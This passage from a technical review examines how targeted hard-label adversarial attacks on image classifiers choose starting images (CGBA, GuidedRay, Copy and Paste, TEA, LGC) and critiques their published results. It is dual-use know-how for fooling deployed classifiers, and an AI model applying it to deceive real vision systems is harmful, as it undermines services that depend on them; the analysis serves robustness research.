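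Nine runs on one original are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, since the 95% confidence interval is about −0.75 to 0.55. The runs were also long enough to make up for almost any starting distance, so they show the final error but not whether starting from a closer image gives a lower error after 1,000 queries. The choice of image may still matter a good deal. Within each class, the worst final error was 1.5 to 2.5 times the best, though with one run per image, some of that difference could be chance.

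### CGBA's search over several images

Reza and colleagues choose by the boundary crossing. A binary search takes about 20 queries, so measuring the crossing for 50 images would take about 1,000. Their initialisation procedure for CGBA avoids most of this cost:

1. Find the crossing on the line to the first target-class image by binary search, and record its distance from the original as the best so far.
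2. For each further image, query the point at that distance from the original in the direction of the new image.
3. If the classifier does not return t, discard the image.
4. If it returns t, find the nearer crossing by binary search and record the new best distance.

Suppose the first crossing is at distance 85. If the point at distance 85 towards the second image gets the label "cat", the attacker drops that image after one query. If the point at distance 85 towards the third image gets the label t, a binary search might find a crossing at 70, and the attacker then keeps a later image only if the point at distance 70 towards it also gets the label t.

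With one image, the first boundary point was at a distance of about 85. With 50, it was more than 30 closer, for about 110 extra queries. This is roughly the number one would expect. The 49 further images take one query each. If the images come in random order, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the best so far, the third 1 in 3, and so on, which adds up to about 3.5 expected improvements. Each improvement requires a binary search of 20 queries, so the expected total is about 119.

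The test can reject a good image. For example, if the line enters the target class at distance 60 and leaves it at 80, the point at 85 fails even though the crossing at 60 is better. This loss seems acceptable because a full search takes many queries.

Reza and colleagues' results for attacks that start from a single random image suggest how many queries those 30 units save. On ResNet-50, CGBA-H takes about 1,000 queries to reduce the median distance to 55. By interpolation, HSJA takes about 2,100 and CGBA about 3,500. The search over 50 images reaches the same distance in about 130. These savings assume that boundary points at the same distance are equally good starting points, which may not be true because the search selects only for distance. However, Reza and colleagues found that CGBA and CGBA-H converged faster from the selected point on ResNet-50 and three other ImageNet classifiers,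 even with the extra queries counted. They show the gain only as curves.

They compared the selected image with a random one but not with the closest one, so it is unknown how much of the gain an attacker could get from pixel distances alone.

### Trial runs from several starts

Another way to choose, which takes more queries, is to run the attack for a while from several starts and keep the most promising. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) developed this method for untargeted attacks in *BOSH*. They ran Sign-OPT on one handwritten digit from MNIST, starting from about 400 random directions, and the final l2 distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55. Against a classifier built from decision trees, the distances ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5.

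In the main tests, BOSH starts with a pool of 30 directions. It runs the attack from each for a fixed number of steps, discards the worst half, and adds new directions resembling those that have done well. It then repeats this, with longer runs each time. According to Xiao and colleagues, this takes about a tenth as many queries as separate full runs from many random starts. The best final result usually came from a direction added later.

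A targeted attacker could fill the pool with target-class images and compare them by their distance after some refinement, which is probably a better guide than the distance at the first crossing. But each trial could take hundreds of queries, while CGBA's search uses only one for most images, so the method suits attackers who care more about a small perturbation than about using few queries.

### Perturbations from earlier attacks

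An attacker with many images to alter can also reuse perturbations already found for other images. The attack in *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019), which BOSH builds on, normally begins by trying random directions. Mathur, in *Initializing Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Using Known Perturbations*, replaced these directions with known perturbations. If v is the perturbation that worked on an earlier image and x is the new original, the attacker searches for the smallest r at which x + rv is labeled differently from x.

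Mathur's thesis reports a significant drop in the initial distance on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which suggests that different images share some of their weaknesses. However, qFool's results show that a smaller initial distance does not guarantee a smaller final one. The comparison with random directions is also mainly relevant to untargeted attacks, because random directions seldom reach a chosen class. In a targeted attack, the earlier perturbations would have to lead to the same class t. An attacker who wanted a hundred photographs to be labelled "dog" would soon have a supply of such perturbations and could compare them by CGBA's procedure, using one query for each.

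### RayS and sign directions

The methods described so far move along a straight line towards some image or perturbation. Under an l-infinity limit, this leaves part of the allowed change unused. For example, if the limit is 0.2 and the target-class image differs from the original by 0.7 at one pixel value and by 0.1 at another, moving along the line until the first changes by 0.2 changes the second by only about 0.03, although the limit allows 0.2 there too.

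*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches only directions that move every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. Each such sign direction d has an entry of +1 or −1 for each pixel value. Starting from the original image x, the attack looks for the d with the smallest radius r at which x + rd gets the desired label. White-box attacks with l-infinity limits often produce perturbations of this form.

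Ray Search (RayS) begins with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole picture. It then divides the values into 2 blocks, then 4, then 8 and so on, and reverses the signs in one block at a time. As in CGBA's search, it first tests each change with a single query at the best radius so far, and runs a binary search only if the change passes.

Before the first success there is no best radius, and Chen and Gu's code uses an infinite one. Since the code also clips pixel values to between 0 and 1, every value becomes exactly 0 or 1, erasing the original image. The result is a white picture with one block changed, such as a cyan band. This hardly matters in an untargeted attack, because such a picture almost always gets a wrong label, but a targeted search can begin only if one of these pictures gets the label t.

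This probably explains much of RayS's poor record in targeted attacks. Yuan and colleagues found that it reached the target class within 10,000 queries in 41.6% of trials on CIFAR-10, 13.5% on CIFAR-100 and none on ImageNet. If their version works like Chen and Gu's, it can reach the same few classes for every original image, perhaps four of the nine possible targets on CIFAR-10.

Their measurements on ImageNet support this reading. The average cosine between the first 1,000 directions that RayS tried was 0.961, where 1 means identical. The average would also be 0.961 if every attempt reversed one block of the all-white pattern and none succeeded.

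Another flaw in Chen and Gu's version for single images is that it wastes queries before the first success. It tries ten radii from 1 to 10, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so clipping produces the same image each time and the attacker uses ten queries to get one answer.

### GuidedRay

GuidedRay, Yuan and colleagues' own attack, keeps Ray Search but uses target-class images to find the first direction. In the steps below, a is a version of a target-class image and n is the number of pixel values.

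1. Pick one of the available target-class images at random and alter it in one of four ways: add Gaussian noise, rotate it by any angle, crop it to between half and all of its size and stretch it back, or change its colours.
2. Compute the sign direction d = sign(a − x), which is +1 where the altered image is at least as bright as the original and −1 where it is darker.
3. Compute the radius r = ‖a − x‖₂ / √n, and query the image x + rd.
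4. If the classifier returns t, find the smallest radius along d by binary search and start Ray Search from there.
5. Otherwise, discard the direction and return to step 1.

The radius in step 3 puts the test image as far from the original, in l2 distance, as a is. The single query, which Yuan and colleagues call the Fast Test, can miss a direction that works at another radius, but the attacker can test 200 directions with the same number of queries as scanning one direction at 200 radii. In their targeted experiments, the search for a direction may use the entire query budget.

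The alterations add variety. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 directions derived from target-class images. In the least varied sets, 38.1% of the directions reached the target class at some radius, but only 73% of the sets contained any such direction. If directions succeeded independently at that rate, nearly every set would contain one, so similar directions evidently succeed or fail together. In the most varied sets, the share of directions that reached the target class was only slightly higher, at 40.3%, but 98% of the sets contained at least one.

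Colour changes worked best of the four alterations on all three datasets. On ImageNet, a random mixture did better still.

### How taking signs can lose the target class

The image x + rd usually differs greatly from the picture the signs came from. The table shows the test for an image with four pixel values, for which r is 0.54.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
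| Original | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Target-class image | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Sign | + | − | − | − |
| Test image | 0.74 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Using only the sign of each difference exaggerates small differences and shrinks large ones. At the third value, the target-class image is only 0.10 darker than the original, but the test image is 0.54 darker. At the first and fourth values, where the original and target-class images differ most, the test image changes by less than the full difference. In a photograph, areas where the two images have almost the same brightness turn into strong speckle, because tiny differences determine each sign.

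If the differences between two photographs follow a bell curve around zero, the sign direction is about 37° away from the direction of the target-class image. The test image is then about 64% as far from the target-class image as the original is. Many target regions are narrow, so a test image that far away will often fall outside them.

HSJA and CGBA can always find a first boundary point in about 20 queries because the line they search ends at the target-class image itself. GuidedRay instead searches along directions that suit the l-infinity limit, and it can use its whole query budget without finding a starting point.

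### Results with one target-class image

Yuan and colleagues' comparison of RayS and HSJA also included GuidedRay and three other attacks, under the same l-infinity limits of 0.03 on the two CIFAR datasets and 0.2 on ImageNet. Every attack except RayS received the same single target-class image. The table shows success rates for GuidedRay and for the best of the other attacks. Those others include Bounce, another label-only attack that starts from a target-class image.

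| Dataset | GuidedRay, 1,000 queries | Best other, 1,000 queries | GuidedRay, 5,000 queries | Best other, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 14.1% (RayS) | 81.0% | 69.5% (Bounce) |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.3% | 1.8% (Bounce) | 30.4% | 26.1% (Bounce) |
| ImageNet | 24.6% | 18.3% (HSJA) | 40.2% | 35.5% (HSJA) |

GuidedRay's advantage is clearest at low query counts. On ImageNet, it reached a 20% success rate after 641 queries, while HSJA needed 1,557. By 5,000 queries, its lead over HSJA was 4.7 percentage points, barely more than the margin of error for the difference between two samples of 1,000.

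On ImageNet, almost all of GuidedRay's failures happen at the start, when it looks for a usable direction. In a separate test with a budget of 10,000 queries, it found one in only 42.0% of trials, and the complete attack succeeded within 5,000 queries in 40.2%. Once it has a direction, it nearly always succeeds, probably because the limit of 0.2 is so loose. If two photographs typically differ by about 0.3 per pixel value, Ray Search has to reduce the radius by only a third. Refinement matters more on CIFAR-100, where the limit is 0.03. There, GuidedRay found a usable direction in 41.2% of trials but produced a finished adversarial image in only 30.4%.

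Combining two attacks might help in the remaining 58% of ImageNet trials. An attacker could search for a sign direction for a few hundred queries and, if none is found, switch to HSJA, which always has a starting point. Yuan and colleagues do not test this combination.

### The effect of more images

Extra target-class images raise GuidedRay's success rate far more than its lead over HSJA. The next table gives success rates at 5,000 queries.

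| Target-class images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 89.1% | 39.4% | 57.9% |
| 5 | 90.8% | 40.8% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 91.1% | 42.8% | 71.4% |
| 30 | not tested | not tested | 77.4% |
| 50 | not tested | 49.1% | not tested |

On ImageNet, going from one target-class image to three brings nearly half of the gain from going to 30. With 30 images, GuidedRay succeeds in 50.9% of trials within 1,000 queries, a higher rate than it reaches within 5,000 queries with one image. Extra images help mainly because GuidedRay more often finds a direction at all, which it does in 75.1% of trials with ten images and 42.0% with one. Thousands of rotated, cropped and recoloured versions of one photograph evidently help much less than a few different photographs.

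HSJA had one target-class image and GuidedRay had 30, so the gap between HSJA's 35.5% and GuidedRay's 77.4% is not a fair measure of the two methods. Reza and colleagues note that their selection procedure would also work with other attacks. A fairer comparison would start HSJA from the best of 30 images, but Yuan and colleagues did not include one.

Finding 30 pictures is easy for most everyday classes. They need not come from the classifier's training data, according to an experiment in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023). A patch attack can change pixels freely but only within a small area, and this one takes the patch's content from a target-class image. It succeeded about as often with 100 target images from the Internet as with images from ImageNet, with nearly the same patch areas and query counts. The result may not fully apply to attacks that spread a faint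 perturbation over the whole picture, but it gives no reason to expect Internet images to work worse there.

### Giving RayS the same image

RayS had no target-class image in the main comparison, which alone could have explained its poor results. To test this, Yuan and colleagues ran a variant, RayS-T, on CIFAR-100. RayS-T takes its first direction from the same target-class image as GuidedRay, then goes straight to Ray Search without altering the image or testing other directions. It did only slightly better than RayS, which succeeded in 3.0% of trials, and far worse than GuidedRay, which succeeded in 30.4%. The paper plots the RayS-T results as curves but gives no exact figures for them.

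Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to their search over varied directions. This probably explains most of the difference, since a single direction often misses the target class at every radius, but the test radius may matter too. If RayS-T follows Chen and Gu's code, it makes its first checks at an infinite radius, where only a pattern of extreme colours remains, whereas GuidedRay tests at a moderate radius. A direction that reaches the target class at a radius of 0.3 but leaves it before 1 would pass GuidedRay's test and fail RayS-T's. Testing a variant with one direction and the moderate radius would separate the two effects.

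Another test kept GuidedRay's start but replaced Ray Search with a cruder method that reverses randomly chosen blocks. At 5,000 queries, the success rate fell from 81.0% to 69.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.4% to 23.2% on CIFAR-100. The lower rates are still far above those of RayS, which uses Ray Search from a worse start.

### Conflicting acceptance rates

Yuan and colleagues scanned 200 radii to measure how often the sign direction from an unaltered target-class image is usable. They also applied the one-query test to such directions, again with 5,000 image pairs per dataset.

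| Dataset | Usable at any of 200 radii | Accepted by the one-query test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.9% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet | 10.1% | 47.2% |

The second column should be no higher than the first. The radius of the one-query test is at most 1, so the scan always includes a radius within 0.005 of it. A direction that passes the one-query test should therefore nearly always pass the scan too. The ImageNet gap is too large to be due to chance, because with 5,000 pairs the margins of error are below 1.5 percentage points.

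Clipping is one possible cause, because the scan clips pixel values to between 0 and 1 and the formula for the one-query test does not include clipping. Without clipping, the test would sometimes query images with pixel values outside that range, such as the −0.04 in the example above, and a laboratory classifier might label them differently. But it is hard to see why this would multiply the rate by 4.7 on ImageNet and by only 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Chen and Gu's code, the original implementation of Ray Search, also clips every query, so an attack built on it would probably do the same.

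Differences in sampling could matter if some target classes are much easier to reach than others, but the paper describes both samples almost identically, as correctly classified originals paired with target-class images.

The results of the full search suggest that 47.2% is the incorrect figure. With one target-class image, GuidedRay found a direction in 42.0% of ImageNet trials, even though it could test up to 10,000 altered versions of the image. If a single test of the unaltered image succeeded 47.2% of the time, thousands of tests on altered versions, some with only noise added, should succeed more often, and most successes would come within the first few queries. Instead, the reported averages imply that successful searches took about 1,100 queries. A success rate near 10% for a single direction, rising to 42% after thousands of attempts, is much more plausible.

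Yuan and colleagues describe the 47.2% as a share of all directions derived from target-class images, which does not fit their other figures. The figures would be consistent if 47.2% were the share of usable directions that the one-query test detects, in which case the test would accept about 4.8% of all directions on ImageNet. The discrepancy remains unexplained. It does not affect the success rates of the complete attacks, which come from separate runs, but it means that an attacker with one ImageNet picture should expect to need hundreds of tests to find a direction, rather than two or three.

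## Building a starting image from parts of two images

Much of a target-class photograph is unnecessary for the classifier to return t. For "lion", the animal's face may be enough, and the surrounding grass and sky only add to the distance from the original image. An attacker can therefore build a composite that keeps the essential part of the photograph and takes everything else from the original.

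Diehl and colleagues expected such a composite to save queries because it is closer to the original image and differs from it at fewer pixels, which gives the attack a smaller space to search.

### What a small patch saves

The l2 distance grows with the square root of the number of pixel values that differ. Two photographs of 299 by 299 pixels that differ by 0.3 at every value are about 155 apart. A composite that takes 4% of its area from the target-class image is about 31 from the original (155 × √0.04), and it differs at about 10,700 values instead of 268,203. Under the l2 limit of 25.89 that Diehl and colleagues use, a composite with a copied square of 49 by 49 pixels would already be a finished adversarial image, as long as the classifier returned t.

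Fewer pixels also make random noise more useful. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the best one is typically about 1/√d. Dividing d by 25 makes this cosine five times larger if the best direction lies within the patch.

Copying only a patch does not help with the l-infinity distance. If one copied value differs from the original by 0.7, the distance is at least 0.7, however small the patch. Diehl and colleagues designed their method for the l2 distance and suggest only that similar schemes could help with l-infinity. The GuidedRay attack of Yuan and colleagues could not use such a composite without modification. Its sign rule gives +1 wherever the composite equals the original, so the attack would brighten the whole background.

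### Copy and Paste

The procedure of Diehl and colleagues needs several target-class images and a surrogate model:

1. For each target-class image, use the surrogate to compute a saliency map, which shows how much each pixel matters for the class.
2. Smooth and amplify the map heavily, so that scattered important pixels merge into one connected patch.
3. Scale and shift the patches at random and blend them over the original. Make 50 such candidates.
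4. Sort the candidates by their distance from the original.
5. Query them in that order and keep the first one that the classifier labels t.

Only step 5 takes queries. Because the candidates are already in order, the first one that succeeds is the closest usable composite among the 50. Diehl and colleagues typically found it within ten queries, about half as many as a binary search between two photographs takes. They found a valid starting image for all 1,000 originals in their test. If every candidate failed, an attacker could enlarge the patches or go back to a whole photograph.

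A small patch can decide the label of a whole picture because the classifier must choose one class, even when the picture contains two objects. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) exploited this by training patches with gradient descent to work on many images, at random positions, sizes and angles. These patches are very conspicuous, so they make poor starting images for an attack that has to hide its changes. Patches cut from ordinary photographs can have a similar effect. In *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, heat maps of the regions behind the classifier's decision highlight the pasted patch instead of the original object.

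Because the maps come from a surrogate, the method may depend on the same pixels influencing both classifiers. Diehl and colleagues smooth the maps partly to reduce this dependence, since a broad patch that covers a lion's face should work on most classifiers, whereas a precise map might fit only the surrogate. They add that any other way of cutting out the object would work, which is plausible because an attacker could outline it by hand, but they did not test this. They used an Inception-ResNet as the surrogate and attacked an Inception-v3. Both networks are from the same family, which probably favoured the method.

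### Keeping the search inside the patch

A composite saves more if the attack leaves the rest of the picture alone. The ordinary Boundary Attack does not, because it adds noise to every pixel. Diehl and colleagues therefore used a modified version by Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*. This biased Boundary Attack keeps the random steps but makes some kinds of noise more likely than others. It has three biases:

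- The noise is smooth, with neighbouring pixels changing together.
- A regional mask multiplies the noise at each pixel value by the current difference from the original.
- The gradient of a surrogate model pulls the steps in a promising direction.

The composite is useful because of the mask, which multiplies the noise at each pixel value by the size of the current image's difference from the original. Suppose the differences at three pixel values are 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and the attack draws noise of 0.02, −0.02 and 0.02. The masked noise is 0.012, −0.002 and 0, which the attack then rescales to the intended step length. Most of the change goes to the value furthest from the original. The third value never changes because its weight is zero, so the mask alone keeps the search inside the patch.

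When the starting image is a whole photograph, almost every value differs, so the mask excludes very little at first. Restricting the noise to the mask also rules out slight changes outside the patch that might raise the score of t and allow the attack to shrink the patch further.

The biased attack was a strong baseline. A targeted version had won second place in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, and Brunner and colleagues used their methods against Google's Cloud Vision service with a few hundred queries.

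### How much of the saving comes from the start

Diehl and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class. The table shows the share of attacks that had reached the limit of 25.89 after a given number of queries, including those used to find the starting image.

| | Closest image | Composite | Composite, tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 queries | 4% | 29% | 32% |
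| 1,000 queries | 9% | 38% | 49% |
| 2,500 queries | 25% | 63% | 74% |
| 5,000 queries | 46% | 75% | 86% |
| 15,000 queries | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| Median queries to success | 5,485 | 1,541 | 1,028 |

The abstract of *Copy and Paste* reports an 81% reduction, which is the drop in the median from 5,485 to 1,028. That figure reflects both the new starting image and a change in the attack's settings. The starting image alone lowered the median to 1,541, a 72% reduction.

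The 72% reduction fairly measures the effect of the starting image only if both runs used the same biases, which the description leaves somewhat unclear. Diehl and colleagues switched off the surrogate gradient in their own runs, while the full attack in *Guessing Smart* uses it. However, *Guessing Smart* reports the same median, 5,485, for a version with smooth noise and the mask but no surrogate gradient. The baseline therefore appears to be that version, in which case the two attacks differ only in their starting images. The match also suggests that Diehl and colleagues reused the earlier result. If so, the two runs may have used different images and targets, but with 1,000 in each run, that could hardly explain a gap of 3,944 queries.

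The tuning's contribution is less clear. It lowered the median by a third for attacks that started from composites, but Diehl and colleagues chose the settings to suit those starts and did not run the tuned attack from the closest image. If tuning had lowered the median by a third there too, the median would have been about 3,660, and the composite would still account for a 72% reduction. If tuning did nothing for attacks that started from whole photographs, part of its benefit comes from the composite.

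The composite helps most when the attacker has few queries. With 500 queries, attacks that start from the composite succeed seven times as often as those that start from the closest image. Some composites needed no refinement. One, a wombat with a patch of garter snake, was at a distance of 17.01 after a single query, but a person could see the snake, so it is debatable whether the image should count as adversarial. The composite also halves the failure rate at 15,000 queries, from 20% to 10%, so its benefit is more than a head start of a few queries.

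One example in the paper hints at why. It follows two attacks on a photograph of a water bottle, both with the target class "lion". One starts from a whole photograph of a lion and the other from a composite.

| Queries | l2 distance, whole photograph | l2 distance, composite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152.68 | 29.51 |
| 500 | 55.30 | 14.84 |
| 1,000 | 52.86 | 11.62 |
| 2,500 | 41.38 | 7.93 |
| 5,000 | 29.27 | 6.19 |
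| 10,000 | 22.37 | 5.50 |

After 5,000 queries, the attack from the whole photograph is about as close to the original as the composite was at the start. From there, the composite attack halves its distance in 500 queries, while the other attack reduces its distance by less than a quarter in 5,000. The two should progress at a similar rate if only distance mattered. The remaining perturbation in the slower attack is presumably spread over the whole picture, where random noise seldom helps. The composite may also have started well inside the target class rather than on the boundary, which would make its first steps easy. This is only one pair of images, but it suggests that the smaller search space matters as well as the shorter distance. Running the composites without the regional mask would test this, but Diehl and colleagues do not report such a run.

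### TEA

Copy and Paste needs a surrogate or some other way to find the important part of a picture. The Targeted Edge-informed Attack (TEA), introduced in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025), instead uses edges, which an attacker can compute from the target-class image itself. TEA keeps those edges and moves the smoother areas towards the original image.

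The attack first converts the target-class image to greyscale and applies a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel. It marks the pixels where the change is within a set range, then blurs and scales these marks to produce a mask M. The mask is close to 1 along edges and falls gradually to 0 in smooth areas.

Let z be the current image, which is the target-class image at first, and x the original. At every pixel value, one update is

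z_new = z + α(1 − M)(x − z),

where α sets the size of the step. With M = 0 the value moves a fraction α of the way to the original, and with M = 1 it stays where it is. The table shows two updates with α = 0.5.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Target-class image | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Mask M | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
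| After one update | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| After two updates | 0.90 | 0.275 | 0.675 | 0.725 |

The l2 distance from the original falls from 1.07 to 0.84 and then to 0.76. It cannot fall below 0.70, because the first value lies on an edge and does not move. Keeping the edges fixed therefore preserves the label early on, but later limits how close the attack can get to the original.

The attacker queries the classifier with the image after each update. The pseudocode differs slightly from the formula. It moves the image by multiples of the initial difference instead of the remaining one, enlarges the step by 10% after each success, and ends this stage at the first failure. In an example that moves a picture of a bee-eater towards one of a spoonbill, the stage took 15 queries and reduced the distance by about 20%.

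A failure of the whole-picture update does not mean that every part of the picture has reached its limit. TEA therefore continues with square patches:

1. Pick a random centre in an area where the image still differs strongly from the original, and a random patch size.
2. Move the patch towards the original, again sparing the edges. The movement is strongest at the centre and fades towards the borders, so that the patch does not create new edges of its own.
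3. Query the result and keep it if the classifier still returns t. Continue with the same patch until a move fails or brings almost no gain.
4. Stop after 25 failures in a row.

RamBoAttack has a similar block stage but uses it only after another attack has stalled. TEA uses its block stage early, then switches to CGBA-H to refine the result. It switched after an average of 554 to 602 queries, depending on the classifier.

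Swaminathan and Akgün justify the mask by noting that the early layers of image classifiers respond to edges and that shapes remain informative when texture is suppressed. But one of the works they cite for this, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, suggests that the standard classifiers they attack rely more on texture than on shape. The mask may still work, since a Sobel filter also picks up fine texture such as feathers or fur. Swaminathan and Akgün report no results for TEA without the mask, so moving patches towards the original image and checking the label might account for much of TEA's success.

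### TEA's head start

Swaminathan and Akgün tested TEA on four classifiers, using 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs resized to 224 by 224 pixels. TEA needed an average of 251 queries to remove 60% of the distance between the two photographs, while the next best method, the Adaptive History-driven Attack (AHA), needed 845. AHA also relies on random steps, but it uses the results of its earlier queries to bias their direction.

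An attack that has removed 60% of the distance is still far from finished. At those query counts, both attacks have an interpolated median distance of about 56 on ResNet-50, well above the limit of 12 in Reza and colleagues' tests. CGBA's search over 50 target-class images got about as close in 130 queries. The two tests used different pairs, but an attacker with many target-class images may have little need for TEA, whose advantage is that it starts from a single photograph.

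The next table gives median l2 distances on ResNet-50. From 602 queries on, the last column includes refinement by CGBA-H for most pairs.

| Queries | CGBA-H | AHA | TEA, then CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 79.3 | 75.3 | 59.7 |
| 602 | 66.8 | 61.2 | 45.6 |
| 1,000 | 58.8 | 52.1 | 41.1 |
| 2,500 | 39.7 | 33.2 | 29.7 |
| 5,000 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 10.2 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| 20,000 | 4.19 | 6.45 | 4.01 |

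The table omits the published figures for 300 to 500 queries because three columns seem to be in the wrong order. As printed, CGBA's median would fall to 64 at 500 queries and then rise to 84 at 602. It shouldn't rise, because each of CGBA's semicircular searches ends no further from the original image than it began.

The HSJA results also look wrong, probably because HSJA was not working properly in this test. Its median on ResNet-50 is still 80 after 20,000 queries, whereas Reza and colleagues measured 8 on the same type of classifier. The CGBA-H figures are close to those of Reza and colleagues (22.8 against 21.8 after 5,000 queries, and 4.19 against 4.03 after 20,000), so the comparison with CGBA-H is more trustworthy.

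TEA's lead over AHA is gone by 5,000 queries, and at 10,000 some other method is slightly ahead on each of the four classifiers. The comparison with CGBA-H is more informative about the starting image, because both attacks use the same refinement. At 602 queries, TEA has reached a distance that takes CGBA-H alone about 2,000 queries, a head start of about 1,400. On ResNet-50, the combined attack stays roughly 1,400 to 1,800 queries ahead at every later count up to 15,000. The gap in distance still shrinks, because at high query counts another 1,500 queries make little difference to either attack.

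On ViT, which has a different architecture, the head start disappears. The combined attack is about 1,000 queries ahead of CGBA-H at 1,000 queries, level at 5,000 and behind at 10,000. After 20,000 queries its median is 4.96, compared with 4.64 for CGBA-H and 4.26 for CGBA. The images that TEA produces for ViT are closer to the original than CGBA-H's images at the same stage, but they are worse starting points for the rest of the attack. The same pattern is milder on ResNet-101, while the results on VGG16 are similar to those on ResNet-50. The differences at 20,000 queries are small and could partly be chance, since both TEA and CGBA-H involve random choices.

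Swaminathan and Akgün do not compare TEA with Copy and Paste, but a rough comparison is possible because an l2 distance of 25.89 in a 299 by 299 photograph means the same change per pixel value as about 19.4 in one of 224 by 224. TEA followed by CGBA-H reaches a median of 19.4 on ResNet-50 after about 4,800 queries, about three times as many as the 1,541 that the biased Boundary Attack needed from a composite in 2019. The classifiers and image pairs differ, and Copy and Paste had a surrogate and several target-class images to work with, but the gap is large enough to suggest that replacing most of the picture at once is better than moving it towards the original step by step.

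### Combining the images in a latent space

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the fine detail of the original image with the broader content of the target-class image. It uses an autoencoder, in which one network, the encoder E, compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers called a latent vector, and a second network, the decoder G, rebuilds the image from that vector. The paper's attack, LGC, runs CGBA's semicircular search on latent vectors instead of pixels.

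The rebuilt picture is always somewhat blurred. To avoid passing the blur on to the final image, LGC adds only the difference between two rebuilt pictures to the original:

x′ = x + G(z) − G(E(x)),

where z is the latent vector that the attack is adjusting. If z = E(x), the two rebuilt pictures cancel and x′ is exactly the original.

The image sent to the classifier is x′ = G(z) + R, where R = x − G(E(x)) is whatever the autoencoder loses from the original image x. If the attacker starts by encoding the target-class image s, the classifier receives the reconstruction of s plus R, and may no longer return the target class t. Khine and colleagues therefore encode the "pseudo-target" s − R, clipped to valid pixel values, so that adding R later brings the result back to s.

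Suppose a pixel value is 0.70 in the original and the autoencoder rebuilds it as 0.62, so the difference, R, is 0.08. The same pixel is 0.30 in the target-class image. If the autoencoder rebuilt this pixel perfectly for any other input, encoding the target-class image directly and adding R would give 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. The pseudo-target's value is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, so adding R would give the intended 0.30.

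R is what the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Much of it is fine detail, which the autoencoder will probably lose again when it encodes s − R. Subtracting R should therefore correct a shift in colour or brightness better than it removes the original's texture. Khine and colleagues acknowledge that the result sometimes falls outside the target class.

In those cases they adjust the latent vector with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, for up to 50 steps to lower the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of t. This requires the gradient of a classifier, which they do not name. Under their threat model the attacker sees only labels, so this classifier cannot be the one under attack. If they used the attacked classifier's gradients anyway, some of the targeted attacks began with white-box access. If they used a surrogate, the attack needs an additional model that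 the paper does not mention, and success on the surrogate would not guarantee that the classifier under attack returns the label t. They also do not say how often this step was necessary or whether its queries count towards the query budget. A binary search between the latent vectors of the original and the pseudo-target then finds the first boundary point.

No experiment isolates the effect of the pseudo-target. Khine and colleagues test the attack without the residual formula, using the decoder's output directly, and get blurred images with distorted colours. They also replace the VGG16-based autoencoder with one based on ResNet-50. In targeted attacks on ViT with 10,000 queries, the mean distance rises from 6.3 to 10.9 but the median only from 5.6 to 6.2, so a minority of attacks must have gone badly with the second autoencoder. Poor starting images are a possible cause, but the paper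 doesn't report the starting distances needed to check this.

The complete attack's results give little evidence of an unusually close start. With ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet pairs, LGC's mean distance after 1,000 queries was 65.9, compared with 61.9 for HSJA. On the other three ImageNet classifiers, LGC was ahead by 4 to 8 units at that point. It did better later, and on ResNet-50 its mean after 10,000 queries was 12.8, about a sixth of CGBA's 77.9.

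That sixfold advantage reflects the baseline more than it reflects LGC. The table compares Khine and colleagues' medians for targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with those that Swaminathan and Akgün measured for CGBA-H.

| Queries | LGC | CGBA-H, Khine and colleagues | CGBA-H, Swaminathan and Akgün |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64.2 | 74.3 | 58.8 |
| 2,500 | 40.3 | 67.6 | 39.7 |
| 5,000 | 22.2 | 60.4 | 22.8 |
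| 10,000 | 11.2 | 50.9 | 10.2 |

CGBA-H evidently performed far below its usual level in Khine and colleagues' test, although the samples of images differ. LGC's distances are not clearly smaller than those CGBA-H usually achieves.

LGC produces images that look more like the original at the same distance. Structural similarity compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and is 1 for identical images. After 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, LGC's images had an average structural similarity of 0.70 to the originals, compared with 0.45 for HSJA's, although HSJA's were slightly closer in l2 distance. Much of LGC's higher similarity probably comes from the residual formula, which puts the original's fine detail into every image the attack tries, including the first.

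## Starting points supplied by other models

Copy and Paste uses a surrogate model only to find the important part of a target-class image. A surrogate can also supply the whole starting image, without any picture of the target class t. The attacker knows the surrogate's parameters, so a white-box attack on it takes no queries to the classifier under attack. The attacker starts from the original image and follows the surrogate's gradient towards t, staying within the permitted distance. Sometimes the resulting image also fools the classifier under attack, which researchers call transfer. The attacker can check this with one query.

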